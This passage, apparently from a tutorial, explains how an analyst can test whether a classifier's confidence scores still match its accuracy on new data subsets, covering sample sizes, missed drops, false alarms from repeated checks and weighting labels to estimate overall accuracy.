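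Each lower level has too few labels to test separately, so the analyst pools their 100 labeled answers. Under the source curve, 70 should be right, and 95% of samples would have between about 61 and 79 right. On Set B the expected number is 59, so the check would miss the drop roughly three times in ten. If decisions depend on answers at these levels, the analyst needs more labels there.

Passing the check doesn't rule out a smaller drop. If 95 of the 100 top answers are right, the true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. Repeating the check also brings back the problem of false alarms. If each monthly check has a 3% chance of a false alarm, about three years in ten would contain at least one. Checking a second sample of 100 after each alarm is an easy way to confirm it.

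To estimate overall accuracy from the same labels, the analyst should weight the accuracy at each confidence level by that level's share of all the unlabelled answers. On Set A, for example, half of the labels would come from answers at 0.95, which make up only a fifth of the data. If the check fails, the analyst can also use the labels to help find the cause and recalibrate the classifier.

An analyst with many unlabelled subsets can start by labelling examples from those whose scores have changed most. But some labels should go to subsets whose scores look the same as before, because Set B would be among them.
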